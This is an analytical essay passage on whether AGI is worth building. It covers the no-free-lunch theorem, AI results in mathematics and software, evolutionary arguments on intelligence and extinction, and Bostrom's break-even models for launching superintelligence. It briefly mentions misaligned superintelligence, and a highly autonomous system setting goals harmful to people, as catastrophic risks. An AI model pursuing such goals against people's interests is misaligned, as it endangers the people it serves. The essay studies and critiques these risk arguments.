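*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses only counting to prove that the labels a learner has seen don't, by themselves, favor any label for an input it hasn't seen. Suppose there are n possible inputs, each with one of k possible labels, and the learner has seen the correct labels for m of them. Then kⁿ⁻ᵐ ways of labelling all the inputs fit what it has seen, and each possible label for an unseen input appears in exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them. For example, suppose a drug either works or fails in each of ten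 patients, and a doctor knows the results for eight. Four possibilities remain for the other two patients. The drug works on the ninth patient in two of these and fails in two, so if all four are equally likely, the first eight results don't help the doctor predict the ninth.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, use the theorem to argue against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. They add that a system with finite energy has almost none for each task if it spreads that energy over infinitely many.

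The theorem does little to weaken the case for AGI, because it assumes that all possible problems are equally likely. In the drug example, this would mean that a drug that worked on all of the first eight patients is as likely to fail on the ninth as to work, which no doctor believes. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption misguided for real situations and points out that it would make general intelligence futile, contrary to our experience.

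Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make the point more precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so data with a pattern has low complexity. Almost all possible data has little or no pattern. The chance that a program can shorten a random string of bits by k bits or more is at most 2¹⁻ᵏ, which for 21 bits is less than one in a million. But real datasets compress well. The researchers took tables of data on topics such as airline delays, rearranged them as images, and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks generalised well, even though the tables looked nothing like photographs.

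That experiment shows that one kind of learner suits many fields, which would also help someone who wants to train fifty separate narrow systems. The theorem gives narrow systems no advantage over general ones, since AlphaFold also does no better than guessing when averaged over all possible problems. A general learner can work by using regularities in the world, as AlphaFold does with regularities in proteins.

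Anyone who promises a general learner should still say which tasks they have in mind, because, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues, any claim about general learning presupposes a particular distribution of tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accused the critics of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and argued that human brains are extremely general because they can in principle learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with limited time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are probably right about people, but a machine that matched people on those problems would still be AGI.

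### What more intelligence has achieved so far

Mathematics should be where extra intelligence helps most, since a proof needs no laboratory, factory or treaty. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations for fluid flow ever break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it.

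Most of the practical value was supposed to come from a deeper understanding of the equations. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said this would probably provide new tools for studying fluids, and so better models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft. OpenAI has supplied an answer without much of that understanding. Another mathematician, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought the proof could help the field after some serious rewriting. Human mathematicians were also close to a solution, so it may not have arrived much sooner because of the AI.

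Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reported rumours among mathematicians about the origins of OpenAI's proof, and the company's denial of all the allegations. Twenty-five Fields Medallists signed a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. If the proof holds up, it is still no small achievement, but it is much better evidence of what AI can do than of what people have gained from it.

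Anthropic's enzyme result is at an earlier stage. Nobody knows yet what the system does, and Scripps News reports that the work has not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary and said they didn't demonstrate gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes essentially the same finding. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude.

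If Mestre is right, people made the discovery first, and it's doubtful whether Claude made it independently. The clearest benefit would then be the time saved. By Anthropic's own estimate, this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. Working out what the enzymes do takes experiments, which is partly why Anthropic built a laboratory.

Software provides the best data on what happens after AI speeds up one stage of a job. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

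| Stage of production | Output with all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan article, that Demirer and colleagues didn't calculate how agents that work alone affect releases, because those agents can't release software directly. The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people take time to find them.

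Demirer and colleagues attribute the falling numbers to weak links. Extra code is little use until people review and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In a simplified version of their model, with one AI stage x and one human stage h that count equally, total output is the cube root of 2 ÷ (1/x³ + 1/h³). If x and h both start at 1, output is 1. If x then grows without limit while h stays the same, output rises to about 1.26, so even unlimited code would increase finished software by only about a quarter.

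This result counts against inferring the benefits of AI from its performance on single tasks, but a defender of AGI can also use it. If partial automation achieves so little because people remain the bottleneck, a machine that could also review, test and release the code would achieve far more. Amodei's argument for a virtual biologist has the same structure. I find this the most persuasive argument for generality, though it has limits even in software, because no machine can supply the users. The study couldn't measure quality directly and left out software that companies write for internal use. It also warns that its figures may not apply to other fields.

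### Whether the intelligence would fit the problem and arrive in time

Climate change and poverty are harder than software, because solving them means getting many people and governments to act against their short-term interests. In *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, de Villiers-Botha makes this point as part of a wider objection that more intelligence might not suit our problems or arrive in time to help. De Villiers-Botha objects to the proposal to speed up AI even if its energy use worsens climate change, in the hope that a superintelligence will fix the climate. The objection is specific to superintelligence, and de Villiers-Botha thinks there are good reasons to try to build human-level AGI, which could take over dangerous work and drudgery, and even to accept some risk.

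The objection is that a superintelligence's capacity to solve a problem depends on which abilities it has. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have very different cognitive abilities, which suit their different circumstances. More intelligence overall might not help them, and could harm them if it used more energy or gave them more information than they could sort through. A superintelligence with every possible ability might solve any soluble problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computing power and time that its answer came too late. A more limited system would be more practical, but its designers might leave out the ability that the problem requires. It would also need enough autonomy to set its own goals, some of which might be bad for people.

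This shows that a superintelligence could fail to help, but not that it probably would. A team of human researchers might also lack the crucial ability, and funders support such teams anyway if the odds are good enough. De Villiers-Botha's case for long odds relies heavily on the weakness of current systems, and parts of it are out of date:

- The chapter describes systems that excel at a limited range of specific tasks. General-purpose models now write software, search genomes and produce proofs.
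- It finds no good reason to assume that fluency in language can turn into scientific creativity. Mathematicians told NPR that large language models now appear able to produce real results that could lead to new discoveries. That may not settle whether the models are creative, but it is a reason to take the possibility seriously.
- It reports general agreement among experts that AGI does not exist yet. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a 2026 article in *Nature* that claims AI already has human-level intelligence. Many people reject that claim, but there is no longer general agreement.

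Faster progress also weakens the assumption that help will come too late. The point about coordination has held up better. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but smallpox survived until the 1970s because ending it also took money, organisation and cooperation between governments. Being good at proofs doesn't make a machine good at raising money, organising people or getting governments to cooperate.

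De Villiers-Botha goes too far in requiring a solution that is morally acceptable to everyone, since hardly any policy is. Intelligence can also sometimes make a political problem easier without solving it directly. If clean energy became much cheaper than coal, for example, governments would have less to argue about because they would have less to sacrifice.

### Capable tools without full generality

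If most of the value lies in particular capacities, researchers could build those and leave people to choose the goals. This is the idea behind tool AI, systems that carry out tasks people set for them. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the best specialist systems, especially for tasks people do badly, such as statistics with very many variables. Where a job needs several of these systems, engineers would design how they work together.

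Their more ambitious overall goal is to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns, but they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. Although they reject the word "general", such a system would be general in the sense of transfer, and at least as powerful as most versions of AGI. Somebody who worries about AGI should therefore worry about this too, whereas a set of separate specialist systems is a real alternative.

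Another option is to use existing general models and spend the next billion dollars on whatever slows people down after the model has finished. In biology that could mean laboratories and clinical trials, and in software, reviewers. This would give up the benefits that only a more general machine could bring, which are likely to be largest where people are the slow stage and a machine could take over from them, as in code review, and smallest where everyone is waiting for cells to grow or a parliament to vote.

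## The argument from evolution that the value of intelligence is unproven

The achievements people credit to general intelligence are all recent, and even farming is only about 10,000 years old. Evolution works over millions of years, and Klotz argues that nobody has shown that general intelligence benefits a species on that timescale.

He chooses survival as the measure of success and compares humans with much older groups of organisms. He argues that intelligence hasn't helped animals through mass extinctions, and that general intelligence endangers those who have it as no other trait does. He names no journal for his preprint, but one of his references reads "anonymized for review", which suggests he prepared it for peer review. Most of the biology he cites comes from journals, so readers can check how he uses it.

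### Measuring success by survival

Anyone who asks which species is the most successful has to choose a measure of success, and Klotz thinks people choose measures on which humans do well. They look at technology, culture and control over the environment, which general intelligence produces, and conclude that general intelligence is the key to success. He compares them to a cheetah that learns to reason and decides that speed is the most valuable trait a species can have.

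He instead proposes persistence, which is how long a lineage lasts before it dies out. A species has to exist before it can achieve anything else, and biologists can apply the measure to a bacterium as easily as to an ape. He admits that other measures are possible. One is biomass, of which plants make up most of the total, bacteria come second with about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, and humans are a negligible share. Another is geographic range, on which humans do extremely well.

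Persistence is a reasonable way to compare traits, but a poor guide to what people should care about. Klotz mentions sulphur bacteria that have barely changed in 2.3 billion years, yet few people would value them above a civilisation. He concedes that the richness of a species' experience might matter however long the species lasts. If intelligent species tended not to last, that would therefore count against the survival value of intelligence, but intelligence might still be valuable in other ways.

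### Old groups and a young species

According to the ages Klotz collects, cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, have existed for 2.7 to 3.5 billion years, horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million, and sharks for more than 400 million. Sharks have survived at least four of the five biggest mass extinctions. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, so horseshoe crabs have lasted roughly 1,500 times as long. None of these older lineages has anything like general intelligence.

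This shows that a lineage can last a very long time without general intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about whether general intelligence helps or harms, partly because it compares groups of species with a single species, *Homo sapiens*. Horseshoe crabs are a group of related genera, and sharks and cyanobacteria are larger groups still. A group can survive while species within it go extinct and new ones appear.

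Comparing humans with other species, especially their relatives, would be fairer. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, cite an estimate that the median species of hominin (humans and their closest extinct relatives) lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after allowing for gaps in the fossil record. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. By those standards *Homo sapiens* is young, but not extremely young. If we count the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, horseshoe crabs have lasted about 225 times as long as humans, rather than 1,500 times.

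General intelligence also does badly in this comparison because it is new. A trait that first appeared 300,000 years ago can't have lasted 450 million years, however good it is. Its short history doesn't show that it will disappear soon, just as a ten-year-old's age doesn't show that she will die young.

Klotz admits that his long-lived lineages are a selected sample, because we see only the ones that haven't died out. More than 99% of all species that ever existed are extinct, and practically all of them lacked general intelligence too. He answers that his point requires only that some unintelligent lineages have lasted, while no intelligent one has yet. That's true, but it shows only that general intelligence isn't necessary for long survival, and a trait can be useful without being necessary, as wings are for birds.

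He says that if humans lasted another 100 million years, that would begin to support the value of general intelligence, and that if they died out within a few thousand, the evidence would be clearly negative. People deciding whether to build AGI can't wait for either outcome.

### Whether bigger brains help animals survive

Only one living species has general intelligence, so biologists who want to compare many species need a stand-in for it. They usually use brain size relative to body size. Klotz cites two such studies, one in favour of large brains and one against.

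Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007), in *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, tested the idea that a large brain protects an animal by helping it change its behaviour when conditions change. They collected death rates for adult birds in 303 wild populations of 224 species, from polar regions to the tropics. For each species, they calculated how far its brain was above or below the size expected for its body. They also allowed for the tendency of related species, and of birds from the same region, to have similar death rates. Species with brains that were large for their bodies had lower death rates.

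Harvard University's *Big brains better for birds* (2007) reports that between 6% and 12% of cockatoos die each year, against about 35% of willow ptarmigan, which weigh about the same but have brains three to four times smaller. This compares only two species, which also differ in many other ways, so it is not an estimate of the overall effect of brain size. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* reports a similar pattern for lifespan.

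Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, studied whole species instead of individuals. They scored 474 living mammal species from 0 ("least concern") to 4 ("critically endangered") by their place on the Red List, the main international register of threatened species. They used path analysis, a statistical method for comparing possible chains of cause and effect, to test 36 models of how body size, brain size, breeding and population density might affect the risk of extinction. In the best-fitting models, large brains raised the risk indirectly. Mammals with large brains have longer pregnancies and wean their young later, so they breed slowly and can't easily replace the animals they lose.

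A follow-up analysis estimated the later links in this chain. On an underlying scale of risk, a one-unit rise in the logarithm of pregnancy length went with an increase of 0.49 (95% credible interval 0.08 to 1.05), and the same rise in weaning age went with an increase of 0.51 (0.16 to 0.81). With these in the model, brain size had no clear effect of its own (0.41, −1.07 to 2.11). In primates, however, large brains also raised the risk directly. The link between slow breeding and risk held among 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit. It disappeared among 40 species threatened by habitat loss but not exploitation, though 40 may be too few to tell.

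Klotz combines the two studies and concludes that, paradoxically, the trait that helps an individual survive makes its species more likely to die out. But Sol and colleagues studied birds, while Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues studied mammals, and the paradox may not exist in birds. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues mention earlier work in which large-brained birds were at no greater risk of extinction. They suggest this is because many birds get help raising their chicks, so a large brain doesn't reduce the number they raise.

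Guppies bred for large or small brains provide better evidence of a trade-off within one species. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which the large-brained lines had 19% fewer offspring. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that large-brained females survived 13.5% longer among predators, while large-brained males did no better than small-brained ones. The evidence from primates is less clear. *Slowly but Surely*, a 2025 comparison of primate species, reports that those with larger brains lose fewer of their young, which at least partly makes up for breeding late.

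The result for mammals also depends on the period. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues limit their conclusion to current threats, many of them from people, and note that natural selection favoured larger brains in mammals for millions of years before that. The biologist Eric Abelson found a similar contrast. Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows* reports that he compared several hundred living mammals and found that those with relatively large brains were more likely to be endangered. He later studied carnivores over the previous 40 million years and, according to UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, found that for most species a doubling of brain size went with considerably lower odds of extinction, although it made little difference to the largest tenth.

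Klotz argues that people judge intelligence over too short a period, but the mammal study he relies on covers only the present, when humans are causing many of the extinctions. Over the longer period he says matters, large brains seem to have helped.

### Who survived the mass extinctions

Klotz treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. If intelligence helped animals through catastrophes, the cleverer ones should have survived more often. When an asteroid struck the Earth 66 million years ago, about 76% of species died out, including all the dinosaurs except birds. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water. The mammals that survived had modest brains, and mammals evolved larger ones only afterwards, as they spread into the niches the dinosaurs had left. Klotz takes this to mean that intelligence helps animals exploit new opportunities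 after a crisis but doesn't help them survive one. In the worst mass extinction, 252 million years ago, about 81% of marine species died out, and he says small, unspecialised animals again did best.

He gives no sign that the researchers he cites tested whether intelligence affects survival. He reports that cognitive complexity isn't among the variables in the main analyses, and he finds its absence from their lists of survival factors "independently telling". The absence would be telling if they had measured cognitive complexity and found no effect. A researcher who recorded the weight and colour of crashed cars but not whether the drivers wore seat belts couldn't conclude that seat belts make no difference.

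Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, did measure brains, though for a more recent wave of extinctions. Many large mammals died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, probably because of hunting, climate change or both. The researchers compared the volume of the brain cavity in 50 of these species with that in 291 species that are still alive. The size of the gap depends on how they allowed for family relationships:

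| Method of comparison | How much larger the survivors' brains were, for their body size |
|---|---|
| All species together | 83% |
| Allowing for differences between orders, such as carnivores and primates | 53% |
| Allowing for the full family tree | 14% |

Brain and body size together were also a better predictor of which species died out than body size alone. The drop from 83% to 14% means that much of the gap lies between groups. Giant sloths, giant armadillo-like animals and large marsupials had small brains, and almost none of the large species in their orders survived. But those groups lived mostly in South America and Australia, where animals had never met human hunters, so geography may explain part of the apparent effect of brain size.

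This wave was not one of the five biggest mass extinctions, and a large brain may be no help against an asteroid. But mass extinctions are rare. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count 18 of all sizes in 541 million years, about one every 30 million, so a species that lasts a million years has only about a 3% chance of facing one. Most species die out at other times, so an animal's ability to cope with ordinary conditions matters more to how long its species lasts.

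Some of Klotz's evidence favours intelligence. He says the most consistent predictor of whether a group of related species survives a mass extinction is how widely it ranges, and that a varied diet also helps. Humans live on every continent and eat almost anything, largely because they are intelligent. Their range and diet should help them survive a catastrophe, although their size would make survival less likely.

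He accepts that no species in any of these mass extinctions was intelligent enough to see an asteroid coming, let alone stop it, but replies that the record still gives no evidence that intelligence helps species survive them. That's correct, but a record that contains no generally intelligent species can't give evidence against general intelligence either.

### Whether only intelligence endangers its owner

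The last step in Klotz's argument matters most for AGI, and it doesn't depend on brain size. He argues that general intelligence appears to be the only survival strategy that threatens the existence of the species that uses it, and he calls this the existential risk paradox. Almost entirely within the last century, humans have acquired several ways in which they might wipe themselves out, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and perhaps misaligned superintelligence. Horseshoe crabs have produced none in 450 million years. Klotz thinks intelligence creates this risk because a species that understands the world well enough to change it deeply can also change it in ways it can't predict or control. For example, the knowledge of genetics that may cure diseases may also produce new ones.

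The claim that nothing else does this is too strong. Biologists use the term "evolutionary suicide" for a process in which natural selection favours a trait that benefits each individual but destroys the population. Suppose some grazing animals evolve to eat faster than their neighbours. They leave more young, so the trait spreads, until the whole population strips its pasture and starves. The idea comes mainly from mathematical models, and it's hard to prove it has happened in the wild, but the process requires no intelligence. Klotz himself comes close to describing a case when he discusses the Irish elk, whose enormous antlers helped males compete with each other but may have left the species less able to adapt.

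Cyanobacteria also complicate the argument. Klotz lists them as a model of persistence and mentions that they filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which is poisonous to many organisms that evolved without it. Cyanobacteria survived, so they aren't an example of a species threatening its own existence. But they show that a species doesn't need intelligence to cause unintended harm to other life on a global scale.

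In places, Klotz makes the narrower claim that no other species has created risks to itself "of comparable magnitude". These examples don't refute that claim, and it seems right. It's also enough for a decision about AGI, because a danger doesn't have to be unique to be worth avoiding.

He goes further when he calls existential risk a "rapid and predictable" consequence of general intelligence, but his evidence comes from only one species. Humans also lived for about 290,000 years before they took up farming, and for nearly all of their history general intelligence produced no threats of this kind. Those threats also required large populations, accumulated knowledge and industry. AGI would have all three from the start, so this history offers little reassurance about it.

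Klotz adds that the apparent absence of alien civilisations would make sense if intelligent species tend to destroy themselves. He calls this speculative. We would also see no alien civilisations if intelligent life hardly ever evolved.

It's also unclear how likely humans are to wipe themselves out. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 paper, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. General intelligence let people settle those environments, which makes humans harder to wipe out by natural causes, but it also gives them new ways to wipe themselves out.

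### What 300,000 years of survival can show

Human survival so far puts a limit on the natural part of the risk. Suppose humans have the same small chance, *m*, of dying out every year. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − *m*, so the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. When *m* is small, this is almost exactly exp(−*nm*), so the chance of surviving 300,000 years is exp(−300,000*m*).

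| Yearly risk of extinction (*m*) | Chance of surviving 300,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1 in 30,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 74% |

A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 is hard to believe, since humans would have needed extreme luck to survive this long. The upper limit we put on the risk depends on how much luck we are willing to accept. If we reject any risk that would have given humans less than a 10% chance of surviving, then exp(−300,000*m*) must be at least 0.1, so *m* is at most 2.3 ÷ 300,000, or about 1 in 130,000 a year. If we reject only risks that would have given them less than a one in a million chance, the limit is about 1 in 22,000 a year. The probability that the risk is below 1 in 130,000 is not necessarily 90%, because it also depends on how plausible each level of risk was to begin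 with.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use this method with several starting dates. Their most cautious assumption is that humans have existed for 200,000 years, which gives limits of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000 for the two standards. Starting two million years ago, with the origin of the genus *Homo*, lowers the first limit to 1 in 870,000.

Only a species that survived could do this calculation, so the record might look reassuring even if the risk had been high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to develop science. If science can arise by chance at any time, correcting for this bias changes their limits on the extinction risk by less than a factor of two. If the risk were very high, the few species that developed science would have done so quickly, and their history would be much shorter than our 200,000 years. The record becomes uninformative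 only if science takes a nearly fixed time of about 200,000 years to develop. They find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, long before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

Fossil extinction rates support Klotz's view that the human record is too short to prove much. One of the highest mammal rates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collect is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which would give a species a 58% chance of lasting 300,000 years. A lower rate of 0.4 would give it an 89% chance. Humans have therefore done about as well as an ordinary mammal would, so their survival isn't evidence that general intelligence has helped or harmed them.

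These limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history, such as volcanoes and asteroids. They don't apply to nuclear weapons, which people have had for only 81 years. If *a* is the yearly natural risk and *b* is the yearly risk that nuclear weapons add, the chance of surviving until now is exp(−300,000*a*) × exp(−81*b*). Our survival therefore limits *a* much more tightly than *b*. Even if *b* were 1%, humans would have had a 44% chance of surviving those 81 years. By the 10% standard, we can rule out only a yearly risk above about 1 in 35. For a machine that doesn't exist yet, the number of years is zero and exp(0) is 1, so our survival so far puts no limit on how dangerous it might be.

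Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they say this judgment relies far more on speculation. They cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the lower figure would put the risk of extinction that year at 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit for natural risk.

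### Klotz's replies to objections

Klotz thinks the most compelling objection is that intelligence can prevent extinction. Horseshoe crabs can't deflect an asteroid, but a sufficiently intelligent species might. He replies that no intelligent species has yet shown that it can prevent its own extinction. He adds that this benefit has to be weighed against the new risks intelligence brings, which humans seem to create faster than they learn to control.

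The first reply is a little weaker than it was, since in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing into it. The last is plausible, but he offers no measurements. The reply about new risks is by far the strongest, and the survival calculation strengthens it. If the risk to humanity from natural dangers is at most 1 in 130,000 a year, a technology that removed them all could reduce the yearly risk by no more than that. If it also introduced a new risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, it would add at least 13 times as much risk as it removed. A defender could answer that the new danger might last only a century or two, while asteroids will keep coming for as long as Earth exists. That is a serious answer, but it depends on humans surviving that century or two.

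Another objection is that survival isn't the only thing that matters. Klotz partly agrees, but he says his evolutionary argument still undermines the practical case for AGI, because the claim that AGI will solve pressing problems and improve people's lives is itself a claim about survival. He is mistaken, because personalised lessons or a cure for arthritis would improve people's lives without making humanity last any longer, and so would most of the benefits that AI companies promise. Klotz has a stronger point when he asks whether goods such as understanding outweigh the existential risks, since extinction would end those goods too.

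The last objection is that machines may not behave like animals. Klotz accepts that the analogy is imperfect and that humans can share what they learn about risks much faster than genes can spread. But he argues that nobody knows how to separate the useful parts of general intelligence from the dangerous ones. He thinks the danger comes from using a powerful general problem-solver, whatever it is made of, in an open-ended world.

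That reply makes most of his biological evidence irrelevant to machines. Large brains endanger mammals through long pregnancies and late weaning, which machines don't have, and burrowing wouldn't help a machine survive an asteroid. The existential risk paradox does carry over to AGI, but it is based on the history of one species, so evidence about other animals, such as horseshoe crabs, doesn't strengthen it. His reply also concerns systems with "real-world agency". A general system that only answered questions would avoid part of the problem, although people could still use its answers to do terrible things.

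### An unproven premise

Klotz concludes that the long-term survival value of general intelligence is an open question, and the evidence supports this. He also states a stronger conclusion, that this value is negative, but says only that the evidence is consistent with it. The same evidence is also consistent with general intelligence helping a species last for a billion years, so it doesn't show that the value is negative.

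Only the stronger form of the argument would support his claim that any AGI will, by its nature, endanger itself, or his related worry that it couldn't flourish. The weaker form is enough to support his request that research programmes explain why general intelligence is valuable, and it rules out the explanation that evolution has already proved its value. Few programmes rely on that explanation. Most could accept the weaker conclusion without giving up their claims about medicine or science, but they would still have to show that those benefits are worth the risk of catastrophe.

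## Weighing the benefits of superintelligence against the risk of catastrophe

Some writers defend building superintelligence by putting numbers on what people would gain and on the chance of catastrophe, then comparing the two. Nick Bostrom made this comparison in 2003 and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. He made it again in 2026 and concluded that people alive today would probably gain from having superintelligence fairly soon, even at a high risk of extinction. The conclusions differ mainly because he counted different people.

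*Astronomical Waste*, his 2003 paper, counts everyone who might ever live. If an advanced civilisation could support vast numbers of happy people, every year of delay means that some of those lives never happen. On this way of counting, even a very long delay can still be worth it if it makes survival more likely, because extinction would remove the whole of the good future and a delay removes only part of it. Suppose the good future would last a billion years. A year's delay would lose one billionth of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain 1% of it on average, which would be worth a delay of up to 10 million years.

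In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the benefits and risks only for people who already exist. Most of them will be dead within a few decades, so a long delay would deprive them of nearly everything superintelligence might have given them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is misleading because someone who declines to play is safe.

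### The break-even risk

The simplest model offers two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Let L0 be the number of years the average person can expect to live without it, L1 the number if the launch succeeds, and p the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. People who never launch can expect L0 more years. People who launch get L1 years with probability 1 − p and none with probability p, which averages (1 − p) × L1. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

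(1 − p) × L1 > L0, which means p < 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, because people live about 73 years on average and the median person is a little over 30. For L1, he imagines that medicine stops ageing and everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

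If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that L1 was 60, the break-even risk would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if each of those 60 years were also twice as good.

Replying to a critic online, Bostrom said it could be "highly misleading" to describe a 97% risk as acceptable. The model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy at any lower risk, if its assumptions hold. He is right, because the 97% mostly restates the assumption that L1 is 35 times L0. Anyone who doubts that more intelligence would cure ageing can use a smaller L1.

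### Waiting for the risk to fall

People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's second model the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year, and meanwhile people go on dying. He sets the yearly chance of dying at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match a life expectancy of 40 years. Waiting is worthwhile for as long as the fall in risk is worth more than the lives lost during the wait. If m0 is the death rate before the launch, m1 the death rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which the risk falls, the best time to launch is when the risk has come down to

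p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and p* is about 19%. To maximize life expectancy, a world that starts with a 50% risk should wait 9.4 years before launching, one that starts at 20% should wait eight months, and one that starts below 19% should launch immediately. Each of these policies includes a launch with a substantial chance of killing everybody.

An early launch makes sense if safety research is either very fast or very slow, and the longest waits make sense if its speed is somewhere in between. Fast research removes most of the risk after a short wait, while slow research achieves so little that people might as well take the chance while they are still alive.

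Bostrom's death rate is too high for the near future. His model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year because it gives everybody the same chance of death at every age, whereas most real deaths come in old age. He reports that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of a world population of over eight billion. With a death rate of 0.8%, the same formula favours an immediate launch only if the risk is below about 6%, instead of 19%. The difference matters less for waits of several decades, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged. But most of the waits that Bostrom recommends are much shorter, and his model overstates deaths in the first few years of delay about threefold.

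### Discounting, better lives and the value of extra years

The next three models change how much a future year is worth. In the first, people discount the future by 3% a year, meaning they care less about a good thing simply because it comes later. Centuries of extra life then lose most of their value. In the second, life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now. The third adds diminishing returns, so ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390.

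The table below shows the cumulative effect of the changes. The delays and the first break-even figure are Bostrom's, and the other three break-even figures follow from his assumptions.

| What the model counts | Break-even risk, now or never | Best delay from a 50% risk that falls 10% a year | Best delay from a 50% risk that falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 97% | 9.4 years | None |
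| With 3% discounting | 44% | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| With life also twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | None |
| With diminishing returns too | 61% | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom says that such changes don't overturn his basic result that the best delays are usually modest. That is true when safety research makes good progress. When progress is slow, a 3% discount rate changes the best choice from "launch now" to "wait 29 years", and assuming a better life afterwards changes it back. Discounting also cuts the break-even risk by more than half. A programme that relied on the 97% figure would therefore have to explain why it gives a year of life in the 30th century the same weight as next year.

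The size of the benefit has a limited effect on when to launch. However good life after the launch would be, it is still best to wait if the present risk of catastrophe is above 34%, assuming that the risk falls by 10% a year and people discount the future by 3% a year. A greater benefit also means a greater loss if the launch goes wrong, so an unlimited benefit doesn't justify ignoring the risk and launching immediately when waiting would improve the odds.

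Bostrom models diminishing returns with the formula u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where x is the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years and γ sets how quickly extra years lose their value. He takes γ = 0.26 from research in health economics. With that value, a person would accept a gamble that either doubled their remaining years or killed them only if the chance of winning were at least about 60%. That threshold seems low, since many people would refuse at 60% too. The figure is also a long extrapolation, because nobody has experience of choosing between a normal lifespan and one of several centuries.

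### When the benefit is wealth

In these models, longer life provides most of the justification for accepting risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept for faster economic growth. As Bostrom summarises the model, a planner who wants to maximise total wellbeing chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption stops adding to wellbeing.

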